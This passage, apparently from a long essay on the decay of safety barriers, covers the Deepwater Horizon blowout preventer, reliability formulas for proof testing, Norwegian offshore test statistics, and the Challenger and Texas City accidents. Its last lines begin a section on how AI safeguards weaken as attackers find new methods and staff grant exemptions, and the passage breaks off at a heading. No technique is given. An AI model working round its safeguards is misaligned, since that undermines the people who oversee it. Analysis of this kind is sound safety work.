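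Another barrier on the rig, the general alarm, was impaired, and in this case people knew about it. Mike Williams, the chief electronics technician, told the joint federal investigation that the alarm was set to "inhibited". Gas detectors could still alert the bridge, but they would not automatically sound the alarm throughout the rig. He said this was to avoid waking the crew with false alarms.

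### Where the inquiries disagree

The Coast Guard and the offshore regulator, which by then had become the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), conducted the joint federal investigation. BOEMRE's *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011) is the part on the well. The U.S. Department of the Interior's testimony about the investigation, *Gulf Coast Oil Spill Investigation Report*, named the failed cement as the central cause. This is compatible with the findings about the preventer, because the preventer mattered only once the cement had failed to hold back the oil and gas.

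The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the deadman system most likely did fire on 20 April, through the yellow pod. Transocean argued that the blue pod had fired successfully and that its battery ran down afterwards. The Board rejects this because the wiring faults would have drained the battery beforehand.

Alternatively, the blind shear ram may not have closed until 22 April, when a remotely operated vehicle triggered the autoshear about 33 hours after the explosions. Video supports this activation but does not rule out that the ram had already partly closed on the first evening.

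Part of the disagreement comes from a testing mistake by Det Norske Veritas (DNV), the engineering firm that examined the recovered preventer for the joint investigation. DNV used a switch on its test equipment to choose whether one or both coils of a valve received current, but later tests showed that the switch's settings were the reverse of what DNV had believed. Reports based on the earlier tests had concluded that the miswired valve worked with both coils on, when in nearly all cases it had worked with only one.

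The Board's account is the best informed, because the complete results of the later, court-ordered tests were not public when the other inquiries reported. It still depends on an inference about the state of a battery on the seabed. Engineering Services also considered whether both modules were working but slightly out of sync. In its experiments, a delay of more than a quarter of a second between the coils could make the valve open in short bursts. It judged this explanation less likely and could not tell how far such bursts would have closed the ram.

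DNV concluded that the force of the blowout had pushed the pipe off-centre, according to a 2011 report on gCaptain, a maritime news site. The blades stuck 1.4 inches or less apart, and 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that the flow alone was too weak to buckle the pipe and that the pressure difference must have contributed.

Another theory is that the pipe bent under the weight of the section above the preventer after the explosion destroyed that section's support on the rig. The Board thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because neither Cameron nor BP supplied the performance data it needed.

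If only a blowout can bend the pipe, closing the well early should prevent the bending, but if pressure alone can bend it, the blind shear ram may be unable to cut the pipe even after a crew has closed the well correctly.

**Was poor maintenance to blame?** DNV attributed the failure to the preventer's design, not its maintenance. PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses* reports that the joint investigation did not find Transocean's maintenance of the preventer lacking, but did criticise the company's training and ambiguities in its well control manual. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, however, called maintenance and inspection inadequate and poorly documented.

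These views conflict less than they seem to. If the deadman system fired and the bent pipe stopped the ram, better maintenance of the wiring would probably not have sealed the well that night. But the preventer had gone to the seabed with faults that could have disabled it in another accident. Physical evidence shows that the wiring errors existed, whichever theory about 20 April is correct.

### How US testing rules changed

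Within months of the accident, American rules began to require a deadman system on dynamically positioned rigs, which use thrusters instead of anchors to stay above the well. The rules required operators to test the system on the rig and again after first installing the preventer on the wellhead, but did not specify how.

The revised API Standard 53, in its fourth edition, also called for a deadman system on every subsea preventer and a test before the preventer is lowered to the well, in which testers cut the electrical and hydraulic supply to the whole preventer. In 2014, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board objected that a preventer with the Deepwater Horizon's wiring faults could pass this test if its batteries were good at the time, and recommended that API require tests of the individual redundant systems. The rules at that time still did not require a test of the high-pressure closing function.

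Other changes dealt with the ram's strength. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore regulation in October 2011, required independent verification that the blind shear ram suited the rig and the well. The ram also had to be able to cut pipe against the highest pressure expected at the surface. BP promised to use two blind shear rams on its dynamically positioned rigs.

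A spare ram may help if the pipe is off-centre, but it can also fail for the same reason as the first, and the deadman system may not have enough stored power to close both. A British review panel therefore declined to recommend a fixed number of rams. It wanted companies to choose the number based on each well's risks and to show that the system would work on demand.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also criticised American offshore safety regulation more broadly in 2014. The regulator, BSEE, required companies to report injuries and spills, but these reports cannot show which barrier is deteriorating. It did not require companies to identify all their safety-critical equipment and tasks, set performance requirements for each, and verify that those requirements were met throughout their working life. British, Norwegian and Australian rules came closer to requiring this.

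BSEE issued a broader well control rule in 2016 and revised it in 2019 and 2023. The 2016 rule requires operators to test the deadman, autoshear and emergency disconnect systems separately before lowering the preventer, and to test the deadman again on the seabed. However, a deadman test can still succeed when only one of the modules inside the system works, unless the operator repeats the test through each of the others.

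## How is the decay of a barrier measured?

Engineers can't observe a latent failure directly, so they estimate how likely one is from how often the equipment fails and how often it is tested. Operators can then compare this estimate with the share of tests the equipment fails.

### The average chance that a barrier is dead

Suppose a gas detector develops latent failures at a rate λ (lambda) of 0.02 a year, or one failure in 50 years of service. Many detectors check themselves automatically. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes these partial diagnostic tests from proof tests. Here, λ includes only the dangerous failures that the self-check misses.

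A technician proof-tests the detector once a year. The interval between tests is τ (tau). We assume for now that the test reveals every failure and that the technician repairs each one at once.

Just after a test, the chance that the detector is dead is zero. After a time t it is about λt, and just before the next test it reaches λτ, or 0.02. (The exact value is 1 − e^(−λt), which is almost the same while λt is small.) A leak can occur at any point in the interval, so the chance that the detector is dead at that moment is the average of a line rising from zero to λτ:

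λτ/2 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01

The detector would therefore fail to respond to about one leak in 100. NTNU's *Chapter 4 Calculation of system reliability metrics* explains that engineers usually quote such averages, although the probability changes throughout the interval. Just before a test, the probability that the detector has failed is twice the average.

The calculation treats λ as constant, but old equipment may fail more often. SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, publishes a handbook of failure rates based on field experience. Its guideline for safety systems in operation covers how operators can update the rates from their own failure reports and adjust the test intervals.

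### Failures that a test cannot reveal

Few proof tests can reveal every failure, and the test at Buncefield could not show that the lever would later drop and disable the switch. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 11. Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide the failure rate into the rate of failures that the test can reveal and the rate of those it cannot. Failures of the second kind may stay hidden until an accident exposes them, an overhaul completely renews the system, or the system is taken out of service.

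The share of failures that the test can reveal is its coverage, C. These failures remain hidden for half a test interval on average. The others accumulate over the whole service life, T, so the average chance that the barrier is dead becomes:

C × λτ/2 + (1 − C) × λT/2

If the annual test of the gas detector reveals 70% of failures and the detector stays in service for ten years, the two parts are:

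- 0.7 × 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.007 for failures that the test can reveal
- 0.3 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.03 for failures that it cannot

The total is 0.037, almost four times the 0.01 that the simple formula gave. Testing twice a year would reduce it only to 0.0335, because extra tests don't reduce the larger part. A test that reveals 90% of failures would reduce it to 0.019, and a complete overhaul after five years would reduce it to 0.022.

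The test results would not show this deterioration. The detector would fail about 1.4% of its tests in the tenth year, as in the first, but the chance of a failure that no test can reveal would have grown from zero to about 6%.

Some weaknesses exist from the start and do not accumulate. A detector in the wrong place may respond perfectly to test gas but never come into contact with a leak. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, describe an alternative to coverage for failures that the proof test does not reveal, in which a separate probability is added to the result. They give no general rule for choosing between the two, but consider it important to ask whether regular testing affects the failure at all.

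### How redundancy hides decay

Duplicating a barrier element makes the system more reliable, but it can also make decay harder to notice. Suppose a shutdown system has two channels, either of which can do the job alone. Each channel fails at the same rate as before, 0.02 a year. Once a year the crew tests the whole system, which passes if at least one channel works. The crew doesn't test the channels separately, so if only one has failed, nobody repairs it.

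After ten years, the chance that any one channel is dead is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 0.181. If the channels fail independently, there are three possibilities:

- Both channels work: 0.819 × 0.819 ≈ 0.670
- Only one works: 2 × 0.181 × 0.819 ≈ 0.297
- Neither works: 0.181 × 0.181 ≈ 0.033

If the system has passed every test, at least one channel must still work. The chance that the other has failed is therefore 0.297 / (0.670 + 0.297), or about 31%.

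The system has passed ten tests and the crew has seen no sign of trouble, but the chance that the whole system will fail during the following year has risen from about 0.04% when it was new to about 0.6%. Testing each channel separately would reveal the dead one, so it was a serious weakness that the two control pods on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer could not be tested separately.

These figures assume that the two channels fail independently, which is often untrue. Two detectors can fail together because water gets into a junction box they share, or because the same technician adjusts both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

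A simple way to include common causes is to assume that a share β (beta) of failures disables both channels at once. Suppose the crew now tests each channel separately every year. With independent failures, the average chance that both are dead is about λ²τ²/3, or 0.00013. If 10% of failures have a common cause, these add β × λτ/2, or 0.001, more than seven times as much. Adding a third identical channel would not help much, since the common cause could disable it too.

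If β is 10%, common causes reduce the 31% in the earlier example to about 28%, because a failure that disables both channels also makes the system fail its test. But they make the second channel less valuable.

### Test results from the Norwegian shelf

Operators on the Norwegian shelf have reported their barrier test results since 2002 to the regulator, which publishes them in RNNP, its annual survey of risk in the industry. The main measure is the failure fraction, the number of failed tests divided by the total number of tests. For equipment tested at regular intervals, it should be close to Cλτ. Half of it is then a rough estimate of the average chance that the equipment is not working, counting only failures that the test can reveal.

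Havtil (2026) compares the results for 2025 with norms set by the industry:

| Barrier element | Mean failure fraction, 2025 | Mean, 2005–2025 | Industry norm | Facilities above the norm in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1% | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detectors | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1% | 10 of 73 |
| Riser shutdown valves, closing | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1% | 6 of 70 |
| Riser shutdown valves, leakage | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1% | 3 of 68 |
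| Wing and master valves | 0.7% | 0.9% | 2% | 7 of 84 |
| Downhole safety valves | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2% | 26 of 85 |
| Blowdown valves | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1% | 20 of 65 |
| Pressure safety valves | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4% | 14 of 71 |
| Deluge valves | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1% | 12 of 73 |
| Fire pumps, starting | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8 of 61 |

Riser shutdown valves isolate the platform from its pipelines. Wing and master valves close a well at the top, and downhole safety valves close it further down. Blowdown valves release gas pressure to the flare, pressure safety valves open if pressure gets too high, and deluge valves release water onto a fire. The long-term averages for riser, wing and master valves start in 2007.

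Detectors and fire pumps do well on average. Riser shutdown valves, blowdown valves and deluge valves exceeded their norms in 2025.

The table uses the mean failure fraction, which is the average of the facilities' individual fractions, so a facility with five tests counts as much as one with 500. Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), the full Norwegian version of the survey, also gives the total fraction, which is all failures on the shelf divided by all tests.

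Whether equipment meets its norm can depend on whether the total fraction or the mean is used. Riser shutdown valves failed 10 of 1,316 tests, a total fraction of 0.8%, which is within their norm of 1%, but their mean for both kinds of test together was 1.6%. Downhole safety valves failed 205 of 7,316 tests, or 2.8%, which is above their norm of 2%, but their mean of 1.9% was just within it. Havtil recommends looking at both measures, especially for equipment with few tests.

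Most facilities had no shutdown valve failures in 2025, while a few had high failure fractions. Part of this spread is chance. Facilities test blowdown valves 50 times a year on average, and at that number a single failed test puts a facility above the 1% norm. Even if each test had exactly a 1% chance of failing, about 40% of facilities running 50 tests would exceed the norm in a given year.

Long-term averages are more informative. For blowdown valves, 43 facilities have a 2005–2025 average above the norm. Some differences between companies are also hard to attribute to chance. One operator, which Havtil does not name, had failure fractions of 5.8% for deluge valves and 5.7% for downhole safety valves in 2025. It was also above the norm for blowdown valves and for leakage through wing and master valves.

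Havtil uses three-year averages to reduce the effect of chance. The average for blowdown valves, 1.2%, was their best since at least 2011 but still above the norm. Results of closing tests on riser shutdown valves improved until 2015, worsened until 2021, improved again until 2024 and worsened slightly in 2025. Downhole safety valves have been above their norm since 2013, but have improved slowly in recent years.

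Havtil sees a positive trend for many barriers. But the share of results above the norm, counting each facility and type of equipment separately, has been fairly stable since 2007. So some facilities still have poor results, even though some averages have improved.

RNNP also measures how people perform. In a mustering drill, everyone on the facility has to reach an assigned place within a time limit of 3 to 25 minutes, depending on the facility. In 2025, people met the limit in 1,269 of the 1,371 timed drills, or 92.6%. Havtil sees no reason to think they would be faster in a real accident.

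### What operators should track

A control room operator cannot use the annual survey to find out which barriers work today. Hauge and Øien (2016), in the SINTEF report *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, treat a barrier's present condition and its long-term performance as separate questions. A valve that passed its last test may have failed since, and no single test can verify a requirement such as no more than one critical failure a year among 40 shutdown valves.

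For the present condition, they suggest a display that marks each safety-critical item as green, yellow or red. An item may lose its green status for several reasons:

- The equipment has raised a fault alarm.
- Someone has blocked or overridden it.
- A repair is outstanding.
- A test is overdue, so there is more doubt about whether the item works.

Operators can follow people in a similar way, by looking for absent staff, expired courses and overdue drills.

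To measure performance over time, the people responsible for a system should, every week or month, review overdue maintenance and trends and compare the number of failures with the acceptable number. After a real shutdown, they should also search the logs for barrier elements that did not respond properly.

Once a year, a facility's operator should review all the failures of each type of equipment, correct any misclassifications and compare the number of critical failures with the performance requirement. The review also covers how often barriers had to act, how often people overrode them, and whether assumptions about staffing, competence and response times still hold. Audits every two or three years supplement this review.

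Hauge and Øien also describe how such a display can mislead. The number of red items may fall because technicians have repaired many unimportant ones, even though a few critical items have failed and raised the overall risk. Weighting each item by its importance helps, but a complete model of how barrier failures affect risk is very difficult to build.

The display also cannot be more accurate than the maintenance records behind it. Hauge and Øien illustrate their guidance with the display on Goliat, where Eni's records contained errors.

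### Why injury rates are a poor substitute

Before the Deepwater Horizon accident, the companies and authorities involved mostly measured something else. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found in 2012 that BP, Transocean, trade associations and US regulators had largely judged offshore safety by injuries and deaths from causes such as falls and dropped objects. Insurance Journal reports several examples from its findings:

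- On the day of the blowout, company managers were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on having had no lost-time incidents.
- A 2004 assessment of major accident hazards on the rig produced 27 recommendations, almost all of them about personal safety. None dealt with blowouts.
- BP and Transocean had received 15 safety awards over the years from the Minerals Management Service, which chose candidates mainly by their personal safety figures.
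- After the accident, Transocean's senior managers still received safety bonuses because of their score on a measure called the "Total Potential Severity Rate".

BP had made a similar mistake before. At its Texas City refinery in 2005, contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating their excellent injury record when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

Injury rates help companies prevent injuries, which are common enough to show a trend. But a handrail that prevents a fall has no effect on whether a shutdown valve will close, so injury rates can improve while barriers decay, or the reverse. On Norwegian production facilities, injuries fell from 5.67 to 5.35 per million working hours between 2024 and 2025. In the same year, according to Havtil, the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities almost doubled to its highest level since at least 2015. The safety-critical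 part of the backlog fell somewhat, so the total may exaggerate the danger, but the injury rate did not show either change.

The Board's investigators thought that a robust set of indicators might have revealed many of the management failings behind the Deepwater Horizon accident. This is plausible for the overdue inspections and old batteries, because dates in a maintenance system would have shown them. It is less plausible for the miswired valve, because an indicator based on test results can't reveal a fault that the tests don't check for. The weekly tests never used the valve, and the crew would have reported those tests as passed.

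### Do companies manage the indicator instead of the risk?

When regulators or managers judge people by a number, those people have a reason to improve it. They can lower the failure fraction in several ways without improving the barriers.

Havtil points out that more frequent testing lowers the failure fraction even if the equipment is no more reliable. Evenly spaced extra tests do improve safety, because failures stay hidden for less time. But if a crew tests a valve every January and again the next day, the second test will nearly always succeed, so the failure fraction falls by about half while the valve is just as likely to fail in an emergency. A technician could also free a sticking valve before the official test and record a pass.

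How serious the decay appears can also depend on definitions and norms. Norwegian operators set different limits on how far from its set pressure a pressure safety valve may open before they record a failure, so their results are not fully comparable. In 2016, the norm for blowdown valves rose from 0.5% to 1%. The 2025 mean of 1.4% is 1.4 times the new norm but 2.8 times the old one.

The number of tests has also fallen. Operators carried out 29,974 tests of gas detectors in 2013 and 17,386 in 2025, and attribute part of the recent decline to adjusted test intervals. Longer intervals should increase the failure fraction, because failures have more time to accumulate between tests. But the total fraction for gas detectors fell from 0.7% to 0.3%, which suggests that the detectors became more reliable, unless operators also changed what they counted as a failure.

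The objection is a good reason not to rely on a single indicator, but it applies to injury rates too. In 2025, companies had not sent Havtil the required forms for 60% of the injuries on the shelf, including 12 serious ones that Havtil found when it checked the data. Without indicators, a regulator would have to rely even more on companies' assurances, which proved unreliable at Goliat.

Publishing the number of tests and failures next to the percentage makes some manipulation easier to detect, because a sudden increase in tests would stand out. Keeping the definition of a failure constant lets readers compare one year with the next. Havtil also compares several indicators with each other and with its inspectors' findings. In 2025, the companies' figures for outstanding repairs to surfaces, insulation and passive fire protection were lower than Havtil's audits of some operators had indicated.

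## Why do organisations live with known defects?

An organisation may keep operating with a known defect for years because the defect looks less dangerous each time nothing goes wrong. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called it the normalisation of deviance when people come to accept departures from their own standard in this way. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

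Vaughan describes a repeating cycle. Engineers find a departure from the standard, investigate it and conclude on technical grounds that it is tolerable. Managers formally accept the risk. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm the reasoning, and the departure becomes the new standard. Each step can seem small because people compare it with the previous step rather than the original standard.

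### The seals on the space shuttle

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were made of steel segments that met at "field joints". Each field joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, to stop hot gas from escaping, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. The joint at the booster's nozzle had a similar pair of rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings.

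In 1977, a pressure test showed that the metal parts of a field joint moved apart, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close. The gap could leave the secondary ring without contact. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement would cause serious problems, and the design stayed the same.

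Marshall's managers accepted in 1982 that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as a part that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several managers still regarded the secondary ring as a backup in all but the worst cases.

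The damage developed as follows:

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | Hot gas removed 0.053 inch (1.3 mm) from a primary ring in a field joint | Marshall gave the problem no tracking number, and the top-level review before the next flight did not hear of it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Gas eroded primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted that erosion might recur |
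| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints and heated a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch and never sealed; the secondary ring lost 0.032 inch | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Gas got past the primary rings in two field joints | The top-level review before the next flight did not hear of it |

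The technical justification after flight 41-B was Thiokol's calculation that a jet of gas could erode at most 0.090 inch of a ring, together with a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inch had still sealed. The margin was only about 5%, although later tests suggested a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal. The original design had allowed for no erosion, but managers now judged flights by whether the damage stayed within the calculated maximum.

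The loss of 0.171 inch on flight 51-B was almost twice that maximum. The calculation had assumed that the primary ring would seal, but on this flight it did not. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the field joints. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, explained that the leak test before the flight had used too little pressure. At that pressure, the putty could hold back the test gas and hide a ring that did not seal. NASA responded by testing nozzle joints at a higher pressure, as it already did with field joints.

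However, the higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas could reach the rings. NASA had found damage in only one field joint in nine flights before it raised the test pressure for those joints to 200 pounds per square inch. Afterwards, more than half the flights had field joint damage. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure went up. NASA and Thiokol knew that the test could contribute to the erosion, but they kept the higher pressure because it gave a more reliable result.

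A launch constraint was supposed to stay in place until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to believe it would not recur. Mulloy waived it six times in a row before Challenger's last flight. In December 1985, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system, although it was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, Marshall's system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

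### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to about 18°F (−8°C) overnight. They had already tested how fast a compressed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real joint, the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second after ignition.

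That evening, Thiokol recommended by teleconference that NASA not launch if the rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any previous flight. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, and Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones.

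Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who argued most strongly for a delay, could not quantify the danger. When someone pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on flight 61-A, at 75°F, he replied that he had inspected the parts from both flights and the soot on the colder one was far worse.

Thiokol's staff then left the call to confer for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior manager, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation, although Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson still objected. Lund testified that Thiokol's team had felt obliged to prove the motor would fail, whereas in previous reviews they had always had to prove it was ready. Nobody told the two top levels of shuttle management about the dispute. The joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) when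 Challenger took off.

The participants had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern with temperature. Including the undamaged flights shows that damage was more common on colder flights. The Presidential Commission counted damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all 4 at 63°F or below. These figures evidently refer to field joints, since nozzle joints suffered damage on many warm flights. Four cold flights are a small sample, but NASA and Thiokol had all this information before the launch.

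### Mistake or misconduct?

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) says she first thought the Challenger accident was a case of managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule. She then compared the three most controversial violations described by the Commission with NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

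If she is right, stricter enforcement would have achieved little, because the waivers at NASA were an authorised procedure and the people who used them could reasonably believe they were complying. By contrast, a technician who skips a test and signs the form knows this breaks a rule, and the employer can check for it and discipline people who do it.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving one round is no evidence that the next is safe. Vaughan disagreed, arguing that engineering analysis and the success of later flights had convinced people it was safe to fly (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Both could be right, because Feynman was judging the logic of the decisions and Vaughan was explaining what the people making them believed.

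But Marshall did breach NASA's requirement to report launch constraints to the next level of management. This supports the Commission's criticism of how Marshall handled information, although it does not prove that anyone deliberately concealed the risk.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan argues that three kinds of signal helped sustain the belief that the shuttle was safe. Some signals were mixed, because flights with little or no damage followed flights with more. Others were weak, because the circumstances behind them seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for example, attributed the damage on flight 51-C partly to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine, and frequent erosion seemed to show that the joint was behaving as predicted.

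Vaughan also points to pressure from budgets and schedules. NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to analyse thoroughly the problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior managers also depended on project staff for information. After flight 51-C, an 18-page analysis mentioned the cold, but the one-page version for the top-level review left out temperature.

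### Rasmussen's boundaries

Vaughan's cycle explains how a standard can shift, but not why it so often shifts towards danger. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed an answer in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes everyday work as moving around in a space with three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money to survive if it crosses the first, and people have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second. The third is the boundary of safe operation.

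People constantly try small variations in how they work. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the safety boundary, even if nobody decides to take more risk. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) reproduces a caption in which Rasmussen writes that behaviour under strong pressures of this kind "will very likely migrate" towards the limit of acceptable performance.

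Organisations can easily tell when costs or workload are too high, because the accounts show a loss or the staff complain. The safety boundary is much harder to see, especially in a plant where one layer of barriers can hide the loss of another. One team's shortcut may also be safe only while another team's barrier works, and each team may not know what the other has stopped doing.

Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because the same pressures could use them up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and give people a chance to learn to cope near it. The model should apply wherever cost and competition strongly influence decisions, including among AI developers.

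### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 involved both processes. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance overfilled a distillation tower about 170 feet tall. Flammable liquid passed through the relief system and out of an open stack, and the vapour ignited. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published its investigation in 2007.

The start-up procedure called for a level of 50% on the tower's indicator, which covered only the bottom few feet of the tower. Operators usually filled the tower higher, because too little liquid could interrupt the flow to a furnace and damage the furnace. In most start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the indicator's range. None had ended in disaster, and BP did not investigate them as near misses.

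On the day of the accident, the indicator was also badly calibrated. It showed less than ten feet of liquid and a falling level when the tower held more than 150 feet. The sight glass, meant to let workers see the level, was too dirty to use, and the separate high-level alarm did not sound. Staff had reported problems with the indicator, the sight glass and a pressure control valve before the start-up, but it went ahead without repairs.

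The refinery also faced the pressures in Rasmussen's model. After merging with Amoco, BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. It asked for another 25% cut for 2005, although much of the plant was in disrepair. The refinery had removed a second control room position, so one operator had to run three units during the start-up. Some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Cost cutting increased the workload, which made shortcuts more attractive and mistakes more likely.

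Texas City fits Vaughan's account less neatly than Challenger does. NASA analysed each departure from its standards and formally accepted it. At the refinery, practice moved away from the written procedure, apparently without any comparable review. The procedure itself stayed the same, so an auditor who read only the procedure would not have seen the change.

### Does the explanation only work afterwards?

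After an accident, investigators know which departure from procedure mattered and can trace it back through the records. The same search might find similar departures at a plant that never had an accident. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, a summary of Rasmussen's paper, argues that workers never follow rules to the letter, so whether an action counts as an error depends largely on which norm the investigator chooses. The operators at Texas City had a practical reason for adding more liquid and would probably have called it good operation.

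This objection has a good answer in the case of Challenger, because anyone could have recognised the departures at the time. Ray had called the design unacceptable more than eight years before the accident, and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned in writing that a failed field joint could lead to deaths. NASA and Thiokol had also set their own limit on erosion, and flight 51-B exceeded it nine months before the accident. Hindsight has more influence on judgements of the teleconference, because the evidence about temperature looked less clear then than it does now.

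The concept cannot be used to predict which accepted defect will cause an accident, or when. Case studies of accidents also cannot establish how often organisations accept a similar defect and suffer no harm, because that would require comparing many organisations, including those without accidents.

The concept suggests warning signs an auditor could look for, such as a limit that is raised each time it is exceeded, repeated waivers of the same requirement, or a problem marked as closed without a repair. The O-ring records contained all three.

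NASA had a second case in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up after insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to regard this as acceptable. The investigation board found strong parallels with Challenger. This finding supports Vaughan's explanation but is not independent evidence for it, because she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as *NASA Revisited* explains.

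Some organisations run hazardous operations for years with very few accidents. This is hard to explain if Vaughan and Rasmussen are right that a long run of success makes people more willing to accept defects. From the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied such "high-reliability organisations", including US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that staff treated small faults as signs of larger ones and let whoever knew most about a problem take the lead. On the carriers, even the most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations.

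These findings suggest that drift is not inevitable. But the researchers chose organisations with good records, so they could not show that these practices caused the good results. Carriers also have large crews who train constantly, which few companies could afford. Formal arrangements alone are not enough. According to Vaughan, NASA's readiness reviews were adversarial and open to all, yet NASA kept approving flights despite damage to the seals.

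### Unknown and accepted defects

People knew about only some of the defects on the Deepwater Horizon. No evidence has emerged that anyone knew about the miswired valve or the faults in the blue pod, so normalisation cannot explain them. The industry had apparently not recognised how pressure alone could bend a drill pipe, so nobody seems to have accepted that risk either. If a bent pipe stopped the ram, ignorance explains the preventer's failure better than normalisation does.

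Normalisation better explains the overdue inspections, the inhibited alarm and the workaround for the 6⅝-inch pipe, all of which somebody knew about. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that the rig's hazard analysis considered failures of the preventer's components but not the limits of its design. But the evidence mostly shows that people tolerated these conditions, not that a limit moved after each success, the way one did at NASA. Silencing an alarm so that the crew could sleep is closer to Rasmussen's account of people reducing the burden of their work.

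If nobody knows about a defect, the organisation needs a better way to find it, such as more realistic tests or inspectors who did not do the original work. Disciplining the crew for a wiring fault that their weekly tests could not reveal would not have made the next fault easier to find.

More testing helps much less when people already know about a defect and accept it. NASA recovered and inspected the boosters after nearly every flight, so it had unusually good data on the seals, but it needed a reason to stop flying. An organisation can create one by deciding in advance how much damage would halt operations, and by making every exception expire after a fixed period unless it is approved again. Reviewers should see the original standard beside the current limit, along with the number of previous waivers. The people who want to continue should also have to show that it is safe. Thiokol's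 managers reversed that burden of proof the night before the Challenger launch.

Sometimes a defect is known, but not to the people who can stop the work. John Young, the head of NASA's astronaut office, called the O-ring "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no reliable backup. Vaughan claims that everyone at the agency knew about the problem and that the real question was how they judged the risk. Testimony to the Presidential Commission contradicts the first claim, although Thiokol and Marshall did give headquarters a detailed briefing in August 1985. Information about a defect has to reach someone who can stop the work, in enough detail for them to judge the risk.

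That person also needs to be independent of the schedule and the budget. After Challenger, the Commission recommended a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. Vaughan reports that NASA created the office without that authority, and that safety staff at NASA's centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. These arrangements remained in place when Columbia was lost.

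Operating with a known defect is sometimes acceptable. Norwegian offshore rules allow it if the operator compensates for the impairment. NASA's waivers let the shuttle keep flying without making the joints any safer.

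## How do AI safeguards weaken over time?

AI safeguards weaken mainly because of changes around them. Software does not wear out, so an unchanged classifier will treat the same input in much the same way a year later. But attackers find new methods, developers replace the model or give it new tools, and staff grant exemptions. The evidence is strong for new attacks, which outside testers have measured repeatedly, and much weaker for exemptions.

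### New attacks on the same safeguard

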